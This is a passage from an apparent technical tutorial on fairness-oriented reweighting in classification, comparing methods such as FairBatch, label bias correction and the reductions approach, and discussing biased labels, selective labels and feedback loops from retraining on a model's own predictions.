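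| Method | Equal opportunity: training | Test | Demographic parity: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch | 0.37 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| Label bias correction | 0.01 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

(Their comparison for demographic parity also lists a test gap of 9.13 points for the unweighted model. That is its equal-opportunity gap, and the correct figure appears to be the 16.33 in their main results.)

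Label bias correction almost closed the gap in training, but the gap was about one percentage point wider on the test data. For equal opportunity, we would expect a difference of that size from chance. The whole census dataset has only about 1,800 women with high incomes. With true positive rates of around 60%, the gap between women and men would have a standard error of about 1.3 points even if the test set included the whole dataset. A model that was perfectly fair in the population would therefore usually show a test gap of around 1 point.

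Adaptive priority reweighing's test gap of 0.08 points is much smaller than that, and so is its gap of 0.06 on the smaller COMPAS dataset. A boundary preference can make a model's decisions more stable, but it can't remove the sampling error in a test set. The choice of settings might explain these results. Hu and colleagues report tuning by cross-validation on the training data. But their demographic-parity gap on the synthetic data, 0.09 points, is also the smallest they found when they tried different settings on the test data, and it used an α far outside their stated range. If they chose other settings in the same way, the reported gaps are too optimistic, and a new test set would show this.

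### What the comparison cannot isolate

Unlike ordinary reweighing, adaptive priority reweighing counts predictions instead of recorded labels, updates the weights repeatedly, and gives more weight to examples near the cut-off. The fall in the gap on Adult from 8.04 to 0.14 points reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

Label bias correction helps isolate the effect of the boundary preference, because it uses predictions and repeated updates but has no such preference. Its gap was 1.01 points, so most of the improvement over reweighing seems to come from repeated feedback, though the two adaptive methods also compute their weights differently.

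When Hu and colleagues test the parts of the method, they vary only α and η, so none of their experiments changes only the label used for counting. Roh and colleagues do not vary that label either. Its effect is hard to test with repeated updates, because a loop that counts recorded labels never stops. A cleaner experiment would use a single update, with no damping and no boundary preference, and compare weights from recorded labels with weights from predictions on the same model. In the running example, this would compare a weight of 1.33 with one of 1.80 for B's positives.

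### Other measurements and other weights

Other adaptive methods differ in what they measure and which weights they adjust. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns fairness violations into costs for individual predictions. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) presents FairDream, a software package for people without training in data science. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) introduces BADR, and *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) introduces FairProj.

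| Method | What it measures | What it reweights | Can it change the training target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive priority reweighing | Predictions by group, or correct predictions by group and recorded class | Cells of group and recorded class | No |
| FairBatch | Errors by group and recorded class | Each cell's share of the training batches | No |
| Reductions approach | Predicted rates by group, or by group and recorded class | Individual examples, through costs | Yes |
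| FairDream | Predicted rates by group in the original model | Whole groups | No |
| BADR | Any chosen fairness measure | Whole groups | No |
| FairProj | Errors on individual examples | Individual examples, with totals balanced by group and recorded class | No |

#### FairBatch

For equal opportunity, FairBatch keeps the overall share of positives in each batch fixed and changes how it divides them between groups. In the running example, A's positives start at 25% of the batch and B's at 15%. The model makes more errors on B's positives, so after each pass through the data, FairBatch raises B's share by a fixed step and lowers A's by the same amount. With a step of half a percentage point, B's share would take about nine passes to reach 19.4%, which is equivalent to giving B's positives a weight of 1.29.

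The step depends only on which group has the higher error, not on the size of the gap. Roh and colleagues prove that, under conditions that hold for many simple models, the share moves steadily towards its best value and then stays within one step of it. A model with bunched scores can therefore keep switching back and forth, but the swings in the weights can't grow. The proof covers only a single share, as in equal opportunity, and assumes the model trains fully at each setting.

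FairBatch is also faster than methods that train many complete models. On a synthetic dataset, with demographic parity as the target, it needed 450 passes through the data, compared with 16,000 for label bias correction.

FairBatch's version of demographic parity is stricter than the criterion itself. When base rates differ, it tries to equalize both the share of each group that are missed positives and the share that are correctly rejected negatives. Only 50% of group A are recorded negatives, so no more than 50% of B could be correctly rejected. Since 70% of B are recorded negatives, the model would have to wrongly accept at least 100 members of B. The model could also reach demographic parity solely by accepting fewer of A's positives, but FairBatch's condition rules that out.

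#### The reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues treat training as a game between a classifier and a set of penalties. The classifier minimises its total cost, and the penalties rise for whichever fairness condition its predictions violate. For demographic parity, the penalties adjust each group's cost of predicting positive by an amount δ. With two groups of equal size, the adjustments are equal and opposite.

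Suppose δ is −0.25 for B and +0.25 for A. The loss is then 1.25 higher for rejecting one of B's positives than for accepting it, and 0.75 higher for accepting one of B's negatives than for rejecting it. These differences become B's weights, and the corresponding weights for A are 0.75 for positives and 1.25 for negatives. A flexible classifier would accept people whose probability of a positive label is above (1 + δ)/2, which is 37.5% for B and 62.5% for A.

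If δ for B falls below −1, predicting positive gives a lower loss than predicting negative, even for B's recorded negatives. The method then changes their training target to positive and gives them a positive weight. The cut-off is then below zero, so a flexible classifier would accept everyone in B. Souverain and Égré report a similar result from applying a version of the method to census data. A random forest that had predicted high incomes for fewer than 5% of women predicted them for all women after the correction.

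Agarwal and colleagues deal with overshooting by averaging the models from every round instead of keeping only the last one. For each prediction, they choose one of these models at random. In the hiring example, if the models alternated between accepting all the men and accepting all the women, each sex would have a 50% chance on average, although each individual model is completely unequal. They prove that the average approaches the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness if the learning rate is small enough. Halving the permitted error can take up to four times as many rounds.

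The disadvantage is that two people with the same features can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search, which tries a range of adjustments and keeps a single model. The permitted violation limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes, the difference between two groups can be twice the permitted amount.

In tests on four datasets, the reductions approach generally matched or beat reweighing and other alternatives. Reweighing traded off error and fairness efficiently but often left a substantial gap. Agarwal and colleagues note that the grid search can produce the reweighing weights when the constraint is equalized odds, but not when it is demographic parity. This is consistent with simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, which found reweighing closer to equalized odds.

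#### Weights on whole groups

FairDream raises the weight of a whole group when the original model gives it fewer positive predictions. It tries several sizes of increase and keeps the model that best balances accuracy and fairness. Souverain and Égré used it on census data to reduce a gap between people aged 17–29 and 29–37.

| | Original model: 17–29 | Original model: 29–37 | FairDream: 17–29 | FairDream: 29–37 |
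|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive rate | 12% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 3% | 4% |

The correction aimed at demographic parity but came much closer to equalized odds. (The exact numbers warrant caution. They imply that 65% of the older group had high incomes, while Souverain and Égré give 24% when they describe the data.)

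FairDream does not reach demographic parity, mainly because it gives a group's positives and negatives the same weight. In the unpenalised logistic regression described earlier, the weighted errors in each group sum to zero, and a common weight cancels out of that equation. In the running example, the average score would stay at 50% in A and 30% in B, whatever the group weights were. Souverain and Égré attribute the result to the loss function, which still rewards agreement with the recorded labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive priority reweighing also trains on recorded labels and does reach demographic parity.

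Tanji and colleagues' BADR also weights whole groups, but it does so to make the model Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model could lower one group's loss without raising another's. Minimising a weighted sum of the groups' losses guarantees this under mild conditions. BADR searches for the group weights that give the best result on a chosen fairness measure, updating the weights and the model together. Weighting positives and negatives separately removes the guarantee of Pareto efficiency, because the total is no longer a weighted sum of the groups' ordinary losses.

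This restriction is useful when a model serves one group badly because it mostly fits another. It is less useful for demographic parity when base rates differ, since parity then usually requires moving predictions away from the recorded labels. Tanji and colleagues report better results on their chosen fairness measures than other Pareto-efficient methods, but those methods have the same restriction.

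*IFFair* (2025) can set a separate weight for each training example. It estimates how each example influences the fairness gap, then adjusts the weights of those that contribute to it while limiting the loss of predictive performance.

#### Balanced weights in boosting

FairProj applies fairness constraints to boosting, which combines many simple classifiers and in each round gives more weight to examples that the current combination gets wrong. Before training the next simple classifier, FairProj makes the smallest adjustment to these weights that gives the groups' recorded positives nearly equal total weight. This adjustment uses recorded labels, although the weights it starts from depend on the current combination's predictions.

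In the running example, the first adjustment would give B's positives a weight of 1.31 and A's 0.78. The second could instead favor A's positives. If the example's model were the first simple classifier, boosting would raise the weight of the 60 positives it missed in B so much that B's positives would hold 26.7% of the total weight and A's 23.5%. To balance these shares, FairProj would lower the weight of B's positives by about 6% and raise A's by a similar amount, even though the model missed 40% of B's positives and only 12% of A's.

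Asiaee and Aryan state that balancing the training weights does not guarantee fair predictions. In their experiments on census and German credit data, a tighter balance could reduce the demographic parity gap. The reductions approach could reduce it further, but with a larger loss of accuracy.

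## Reweighting when the recorded labels are biased

So far, we have judged a model's errors against the recorded labels. Suppose instead that group B really has 250 positives, as many as group A, and that a biased reviewer marked 100 of them negative. The dataset would still contain 150 recorded positives in B, and reweighing would still give them a weight of 1.33.

### How a record can misstate the outcome

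Many labels are human judgements. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give the example of software that learns to score résumés from a biased hiring manager's past scores.

Other labels measure the wrong thing. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to be fair?* that the health-care algorithm mentioned earlier underestimated Black patients' needs because it used health costs as a stand-in for needs, and less money had historically gone to Black patients than to other patients with the same needs.

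A sample can also be misleading even when its labels are correct. The Dutch tax administration trained a fraud model on a file that relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues suggest that people may have reported non-Dutch residents more readily than Dutch residents for the same conduct.

Some outcomes are known only for people who were selected or tested, such as a lender's approved applicants. Hospitals often record untested patients as healthy.

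### Why predictions do not reveal the error

Suppose B has 250 people with high test scores and 250 with low ones. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are truly positive. The reviewer wrongly labels 40% of the truly positive people in B as negative, regardless of their scores.

| Members of B | People | True positives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
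| High scores | 250 | 200 | 120 | 130 |
| Low scores | 250 | 50 | 30 | 220 |

A model that uses both group and test score would accept the high scorers in A and reject everyone in B, because recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives even among B's high scorers. The true gap between the groups' positive rates is zero, the recorded gap is 20 points and the predicted gap is 50 points. Weights computed from these decisions would therefore start from a larger error than weights computed from the recorded labels. Averaging the model's probabilities instead would give 30% for B, the same as the recorded rate.

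Testing the model on the same records doesn't reveal the problem either. The model rejects everyone in B, which matches 70% of B's records, while the right rule, which accepts high scorers in both groups, matches 68%. Measured against true outcomes, the right rule is correct for 80% of B and the model for 50%.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar reversal. It studied models that mark which pixels belong to an object, trained on outlines that left out the objects' edges. A model that seemed to mark too much when compared with those outlines marked too little when compared with the correct ones. On a dataset of faces, three types of fairness method gave little or no improvement.

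Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much of the label error a model reproduces. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but kept the original labels for testing. They left the protected attribute out of the models' inputs. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates over ten runs, in percentage points. The last column shows how well the other features identify the group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

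| Dataset and attribute | No labels changed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Identifiability of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 8 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| US employment, race | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

The gap in true positive rates grows more when features reveal the group, because the model learns to give that group lower scores. Otherwise, the changed labels lower the true positive rate of both groups. Removing the feature most strongly linked to the protected attribute greatly reduced unfairness on Adult when that attribute was marital status, but made little difference on the employment data.

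When 20% of positive labels were changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Adding more examples from a group may therefore help little if their labels are biased.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require correct labels and rises when a model separates positives from negatives less well in the disadvantaged group. It responded to the changed labels on nearly every dataset, though barely on COMPAS. They concede that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from data that accurately reflect a difference between groups.

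### Label bias correction

Jiang and Nachum's label bias correction, one of the adaptive methods already compared on Adult and COMPAS, is based on a theory of how labels become biased. They assume that each person has a true probability of a positive label, and that these probabilities satisfy a chosen fairness criterion exactly. They also assume that the labeller is biased but tries to be accurate, so the recorded probabilities are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another.

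This assumption leads to the formula

recorded P(y | x) ∝ true P(y | x) · exp(−Σₖ λₖ cₖ(x, y)),

where cₖ expresses a fairness constraint and λₖ is the strength of the bias that violates it. For demographic parity, the formula reduces to one number, λ, for each group:

recorded odds = true odds × exp(−λ).

The bias therefore shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount, and group weights can undo this kind of shift. Positives get a weight of exp(λ) / (1 + exp(λ)) and negatives get 1 / (1 + exp(λ)).

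If λ is 0.69 for a group, the bias halves the odds of a positive record, and the weights are 2/3 for positives and 1/3 for negatives. Among 100 people with a true probability of 60%, about 43 have positive records. Their combined weight is 28.6 out of a total of 47.6, which restores the 60%. Among 100 people with a true probability of 20%, about 11 have positive records, and the weights restore the 20%.

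These two sets of 100 people no longer count equally, because their total weights are 47.6 and 37.0. Jiang and Nachum prove that, for any loss function, weighted training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels with some kinds of people counted more than others, as happens here. As with weights assigned by prediction, the uneven counting matters only for a model too simple to fit each kind of person separately.

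They also prove that a suitably flexible model's estimates approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features, halving the general error bound takes about 17 million times as much data, although they give another bound for data with a simpler structure.

The practitioner does not know λ, so the method finds it with a loop:

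1. Train a model with equal weights, setting every λ to zero.
2. Subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from each group's rate. This difference is the group's violation.
3. Multiply the violation by a step size and subtract the result from the group's λ.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain and repeat from step 2.

Jiang and Nachum used a step size of 1 and 100 rounds. In the example with test scores, the first model accepts nobody in B and 25% of people overall. B's violation is −0.25, so its λ becomes 0.25 and its positives count 1.28 times as much as its negatives. Among B's high scorers, positives now outweigh negatives by 154 to 130. The retrained model accepts half of each group, so the weights stop changing.

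### Where the information about the truth comes from

The loop uses the predictions only to measure how far the current model is from demographic parity. The method can treat that distance as a sign of label bias because it assumes that the true labels satisfy demographic parity.

Suppose the reviewer was fair, and B's high scorers really are positive 48% of the time and its low scorers 12%. The dataset would be identical, so the loop would produce the same predictions, weights and final model. Reweighting would then increase the errors in B from 150 to 160. If the reviewer was biased, reweighting reduces them from 250 to 100. The data can't show which case applies. Ionescu and colleagues' simulations show that reweighting accurate labels can leave one group with more missed cases.

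For equal opportunity, which depends on the unknown true positives, Jiang and Nachum measure the violation using the recorded labels instead.

They tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets. The table gives the demographic parity results on test data. The violation is the difference, in percentage points, between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| Dataset | Violation, unweighted | Violation, corrected | Error, unweighted | Error, corrected |
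|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.73 | 0.37 | 14.15% | 16.51% |
| Bank marketing | 3.49 | 0.56 | 9.41% | 9.63% |
| COMPAS | 20.45 | 1.55 | 31.49% | 35.44% |
| Communities and crime | 42.11 | 1.07 | 11.62% | 30.06% |
| German credit | 7.66 | 1.37 | 24.85% | 25.15% |

The method nearly removed the violation on every dataset. When it was used for equal opportunity on Adult, the violation fell from 11.95 to 0.92 points and error rose only to 14.46%. Demographic parity was harder to reach on Adult without group as an input. The violation fell from 11.08 to 3.34 points, while error rose from 14.19% to 17.37%.

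The error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so these results don't show that the model moved closer to the truth. If those labels are biased, some of the added errors are corrections. In the Adult dataset, though, the labels record income, and there is no particular reason to think the census understated women's incomes, so the "true" labels would have to describe what people would have earned in a fairer society.

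Jiang and Nachum ran one experiment in which they knew the true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the digit 2. This raised the share of images labelled 2 from 10% to about 28%. Their method adjusted the weights to make the model predict 2 about 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Training on the true labels | 97.85% |
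| No correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the trained model's outputs | 89.79% |
| Adding the constraint to the training objective | 94.05% |
| Label bias correction | 97.00% |

The weights recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. But the researchers knew the correct rate was 10%, and a practitioner with biased lending or hiring records does not know the correct rate.

### When reweighting recovers the best classifier

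Jiang and Nachum's formula doesn't fit the reviewer in our example, who changed labels at random. Favier and colleagues prove that random label changes alter the probabilities linearly if their rates depend only on group and true label. Here, each recorded probability in B is 0.6 times the true one. By contrast, leaving examples out at such rates multiplies the odds by a constant, so group weights can undo it exactly.

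The reviewer reduces the odds of a positive label from 4 to 0.92 for B's high scorers, and from 0.25 to 0.14 for its low scorers. No single pair of weights can restore both odds, but weights can still restore the right decisions, and Blum and Stangl work out when they do.

The proofs assume unlimited data. They also assume that group A's recorded labels are correct and that some of group B's positives are recorded as negatives at random. Finally, they assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, with errors spread evenly so that everyone it accepts is equally likely to be positive.

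Under these conditions, they multiply the weight of B's recorded positives by a factor Z, so that the weighted ratio of positives to negatives in B matches the ratio in A:

Z = [1 − p(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − p)].

Here p is the true base rate of both groups and v is the share of B's positives that became negatives. With p at 50% and v at 40%, Z is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33.

| Members of B | Recorded positives | Weighted positives | Recorded negatives | Decision with weights |
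|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 120 | 280 | 130 | Accept |
| Low scores | 30 | 70 | 220 | Reject |

Any factor between 1.08 and 7.33 would give the same decisions. Ordinary reweighing is equivalent to a factor of 1.56 in B, so it would also work here.

The range is this wide only because the example has two kinds of people. When probabilities vary continuously, the exact factor matters. With 40% of positives recorded as negatives, a true probability of 50% appears in the records as 30%, so the ideal factor is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 20%, Blum and Stangl's formula would give only 1.83, and the model would reject members of B with a true probability below 59%.

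Ordinary reweighing is also too strict when probabilities vary continuously. It sets the cut-off in recorded probability at 60% for A and 39% for B, which in B corresponds to a true probability of 65%. It moves both groups towards an overall positive rate of 40%, which is too low because of the missing positives. Blum and Stangl avoid this by matching B to A, but they have to know which group's labels to trust.

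#### Groups with different base rates

The correction is wrong when the groups' true base rates differ. Suppose B's true base rate is 40% and the reviewer changed a quarter of its positives to negatives. The recorded rate is again 30%, and matching B to A again gives a factor of 2.33, although the ideal is now 1.67. The model would accept members of B at a true probability of 40% but require 50% from members of A. From the records, the practitioner can estimate only the product of B's base rate and the share of its positives that kept their labels, and so needs outside evidence about one of them.

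#### Two biases that hide each other

Reweighting can also fail when the base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl consider a case where the best classifier makes no errors and the true base rate is 25% in both groups. Suppose B has 100 positives and 300 negatives. Two-thirds of the negatives never enter the dataset, and half the positives are recorded as negatives. The dataset then has 50 recorded positives out of 200, or 25%, so the two groups' recorded rates match and every weight is 1. But only 50 of the 100 true positives are recorded as positive, so a model would do equally well on the records by accepting exactly the true positives in B or by rejecting everyone in B.

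Blum and Stangl's main result is that training under an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the right classifier even in this case, if group A is large enough and the outcomes are predictable enough. For example, the constraint always works if group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

The equal-opportunity constraint works because random label changes leave the true positive rate intact. In the example with test scores, the right rule accepts 120 of B's 150 recorded positives and 200 of A's 250, or 80% in each group. The measured false positive rates are 37% for B and 20% for A, because many of B's recorded negatives are really positives. An equalized-odds constraint would therefore exclude the right rule. By the same reasoning, that rule would be a stopping point for the equal-opportunity version of adaptive priority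 reweighing but not for the equalized-odds version.

#### Checking whether the errors are random

Predictions can help test whether labels were changed at random, although they cannot reveal the true base rate. The model in the original running example flagged 60% of B's recorded positives but only 10 of its 350 recorded negatives. If 100 of those negatives were really positives with similar features, the model should have flagged about 60 of them. Either fewer than 20 of the negatives are mislabeled positives, or the mislabeled people look different from the recorded positives. The second explanation would fit a reviewer who gave A's weaker candidates the benefit of the doubt but not B's. This check should use people outside the training data.

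### Outcomes known only for selected people

Suppose a lender had approved only the 260 members of A and 100 members of B whom the original model predicted positive. It would know that 220 of those in A and 90 of those in B repaid, but not whether the other 640 people would have. Without further assumptions, the share who would repay could be anywhere from 44% to 92% in A and from 18% to 98% in B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this approach to a model's errors and its trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and shows that the data identify both only partially without assumptions about selection.

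*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows why a lender can't measure equal opportunity using only the people it approved. Everyone known to have repaid got a loan, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups. In the running example, this would hide a 28-point gap.

Predicting the missing labels can introduce a different error. For a group with rejection rate r, let ε be the average predicted label minus the average true label among rejected people. Then

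estimated base rate = true base rate + rε.

The model rejected 80% of B, and 15% of those people were positive. If a second model predicted that only 5% of them were positive, B's estimated base rate would be 30% − 0.8 × 10%, or 22%. The same prediction error distorts this estimate more in a group with a higher rejection rate.

Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm gives extra weight to approved people who resemble those it rejects. The weights depend on how often earlier policies approved similar people, not on how often either kind of label occurs. The algorithm also approves some riskier applicants to learn about people it would otherwise reject.

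In a simulation where credit scores rose after repayment and fell after default, the average gap in true positive rates was 0.03 for the new algorithm, 0.05 for a method with access to all the true labels, and between 0.30 and 0.41 for the four standard methods. Three of the standard methods were designed to be fair but measured fairness only among approved people. The new algorithm's reward was 1,246, about a quarter lower than the standard methods' rewards of around 1,625.

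The method worked less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise the groups' chances of passing an exam. The average gap was 0.12, which was above the target of 0.05 but below the 0.14 to 0.18 for the standard methods. The theory also requires that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of approval under an earlier policy, but many lenders have fixed rules that give some applicants no chance.

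### Filling in missing labels with pseudo-labels

Recording untested patients as negative biases the labels when doctors test one group less often. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call such differences in testing rates disparate censorship.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared testing rates in emergency departments at two US hospitals, matching visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had blood cultures, which detect serious infections. If the tests were equally likely to be positive in both groups, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections. Troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were instead more common among Black patients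 (19.3%) than White patients (17.2%). The Michigan hospital had similar differences. The direction of the label bias can therefore depend on the test.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, try to correct this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model. They first train an outcome model on tested patients only. They also train a model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, t, from the patient's features and group.

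In each round, tested patients keep their results. Untested patients get the outcome model's current probability as a pseudo-label, Q. The procedure then retrains the outcome model to minimise

L(Q, s) + Q · L(ỹ, s · t),

where L is log loss, s is the patient's new score and ỹ is the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone untested. For tested patients, Q is the test result.

The first term keeps the score close to the pseudo-label. The second term lowers the scores of untested patients, and lowers them more for patients who were likely to be tested. With a pseudo-label of 40%, the best new score is about 30% if t is 90%, but 39% if t is 10%. Untested patients in a group that doctors rarely test therefore keep more of their estimated risk. If each score could move freely, repeated rounds would push every untested patient's score towards zero. Tested patients with similar features prevent this,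 because the same model has to fit their results.

The method assumes that group affects who gets tested but has no effect on the outcome given the patient's features. The groups' overall illness rates can still differ, as long as the features account for the difference. The method also assumes that tests are accurate and that no unrecorded symptom influences both testing and illness. Like Jiang and Nachum's method, it relies on an assumption about how groups differ, but it also learns from real test results.

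Chang and Wiens first tested the method on simulated data with 20,000 training examples. In the main comparison, doctors tested 25% of people, and the group with half the illness rate was twice as likely to be tested. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. They measured fairness as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot true positive rates against false positive rates.

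Treating untested people as negative gave a median AUC of 0.657. The new method raised it to 0.787, and training only on tested people gave 0.815. But the new method was more reliable across different simulated relationships between features and illness, with a lowest AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested people. Its median fairness gap was 0.030, slightly below the next best method's 0.034.

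The second test used records from 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors had tested about 90% of these patients, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them using simulated testing rules. In the main comparison, the method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Its fairness gap was 0.105. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps but lower AUCs.

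The method's advantage depends on how many people are tested and which groups they come from. In the simulations, every method reduced bias poorly when few people were tested, and training only on tested people was good enough when many were. The method was also no longer clearly better than the others when the group with less illness was tested less often. It can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested, because their pseudo-labels come entirely from a model trained on other people.

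## Retraining a classifier on its own weighted outputs

Adaptive reweighting uses predictions to update the weights but keeps the recorded labels as training targets. A practitioner who has few recorded labels may instead train the next model on the current model's predictions. In the running example, the second model would learn from the first model's 360 positive and 640 negative predictions, with weights computed from those same predictions.

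### Weighted data that look fair

With the weights already computed from prediction counts, A has 180 weighted positives out of 500. The table shows group B.

| Members of B | People | Recorded label | Training target | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised positives | 90 | Positive | Positive | 1.80 | 162 |
| Wrongly flagged negatives | 10 | Negative | Positive | 1.80 | 18 |
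| Missed positives | 60 | Positive | Negative | 0.80 | 48 |
| Recognised negatives | 340 | Negative | Negative | 0.80 | 272 |

B also has 180 weighted positives out of 500, so both groups have a weighted positive rate of 36% and the weighted data has perfect demographic parity. But B's 60 missed positives are now negative training examples. When the target was the recorded label, weighting by prediction only reduced the loss from missing these people. Now the second model's loss rises if it correctly classifies them as positive, whatever their weights.

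The weights also lose most of their influence over the predictions. Ordinary reweighing multiplies the odds of a positive label among people with the same features. With predicted labels, everyone with the same features and group has the same label, so the odds are zero or infinite, and multiplying them changes nothing. A second model that can copy the first model will again predict positive for 52% of A and 20% of B, whatever the weights are.

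Even a logistic regression can fit every label if the labels are the predictions of another logistic regression with the same inputs, because a linear boundary perfectly separates the first model's positives from its negatives. The effect of the weights then fades with training, as it does in large networks that fit every label.

A test against the predicted labels would not detect any of this, because the copy would have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. The gap between the groups would still be 28 points when measured against the recorded labels.

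### Errors over several generations

Errors don't grow if each new model copies its predecessor exactly. In practice, a new model usually makes some errors of its own, because it trains on different people or has too few examples to make an exact copy. The next model then trains on predictions that combine both models' errors.

Suppose every generation has the first model's true and false positive rates, measured against the labels it inherits. If a group's predicted positive rate is q in one generation, the next generation's rate is

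FPR + (TPR − FPR) × q.

For B, the second generation's rate is 0.029 + 0.571 × 0.20, or 14.3%.

| Generation | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 20.0% | 32.0 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 39.2 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 11.0% | 43.5 |
| 5 | 55.8% | 8.1% | 47.7 |
| Limit | 57.1% | 6.7% | 50.5 |

Each group's rate settles where the model adds as many positives as it loses, which happens at

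FPR / (FPR + FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate. The base rate does not appear in this formula. Two groups with identical records would drift apart if the model made different errors in each, and two groups with different records would converge if its error rates were the same in both.

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two kinds of error, so a more accurate model can reach the same limit. If all the error rates were a tenth as large, the limits would still be 57.1% and 6.7%, but Group B would take about 16 generations to get halfway there, instead of one or two.

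The labels also become less informative. If each generation's errors fall at random among people with the same inherited label, B's true positive rate, measured against the original records, drops from 60% to 37% in the second generation. In the limit, an actual positive in B is no more likely than an actual negative to get a positive prediction.

This model is pessimistic. It assumes constant error rates and random errors, whereas real errors are more common near the cut-off and a flexible model would copy most labels correctly. It also assumes that new people resemble the old ones.

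#### Adding fresh labels

Adding correct labels for new, randomly chosen people limits the drift. If these people make up a share f of each group's training set, the rate of positive labels in training is f × base rate + (1 − f) × q, where q is the positive rate among the remaining labels. The model's error rates then apply to that mixture.

| Share of fresh labels | Group A settles at | Group B settles at | Gap (points) |
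|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 6.7% | 50.5 |
| 10% | 55.7% | 9.4% | 46.3 |
| 50% | 53.1% | 16.0% | 37.1 |
| 100% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 32.0 |

Fresh labels cannot bring the gap below 32 points, because this kind of model has a gap that large even when trained on correct labels. Reducing it further requires a better model or weights that correct its errors.

#### What weights can change

Weights can help by favouring the fresh labels. If half the training labels are fresh, giving each one three times the weight of an inherited label has the same effect as a 75% share of fresh labels, and the gap settles at 34.1 points. This requires a record of which labels came from a model.

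Weights based on group and predicted label can also change the error rates of a model that doesn't copy its targets exactly. If the weights gave the second model group A's error rates in both groups, measured against the inherited labels, it would accept 88 of the 100 people in group B whom the first model accepted and 64 of the 400 it rejected. That is 152 people, or 30.4% of the group, which is almost exactly B's true base rate.

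If those changes fell at random, however, only about 89 of the 152 would be actual positives, one fewer than the first model found. The number of wrongly flagged people would rise from 10 to about 63. A model with useful rankings would do better, since the missed positives probably look more like the accepted people than the other rejected people do. But that information comes from the features and the original labels, not from the weights.

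### Drawing labels from the scores

A cut-off discards the model's uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. If a model can't tell them apart and always predicts the more likely class, it labels everyone a nurse, and the next model learns from data with no doctor labels. If it labels a random two-thirds as nurses, the proportion stays the same. Their theory links bias amplification to how closely a model's outputs resemble samples from its training distribution.

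In the running example, this would mean giving someone with a score of 15% a positive label 15% of the time. If B's scores are calibrated, about 150 of its 500 members would get positive labels, the same number as in the records. Many individual labels would be wrong, but the second model would be trained on the right proportion of positives among people with similar scores. Weights would work again because the odds would no longer be zero or infinite. The weight for B's positives would be about 1.33, as in ordinary reweighing.

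This method preserves whatever the scores contain. If a biased reviewer lowered B's recorded rate, the sampled labels will reproduce the lower rate.

### Who gains from pseudo-labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a larger unlabelled one, often with pseudo-labels. It usually raises average accuracy, but *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) shows that the gains can be very unequal.

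They analyse a simple version in which a model trains on the labelled data, labels the rest, and trains once more on everything. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the final error rate is no higher than

(first model's error rate) × (unlabelled share) + (uncertainty of the pseudo-labels) + √(2 log(4/δ) / N),

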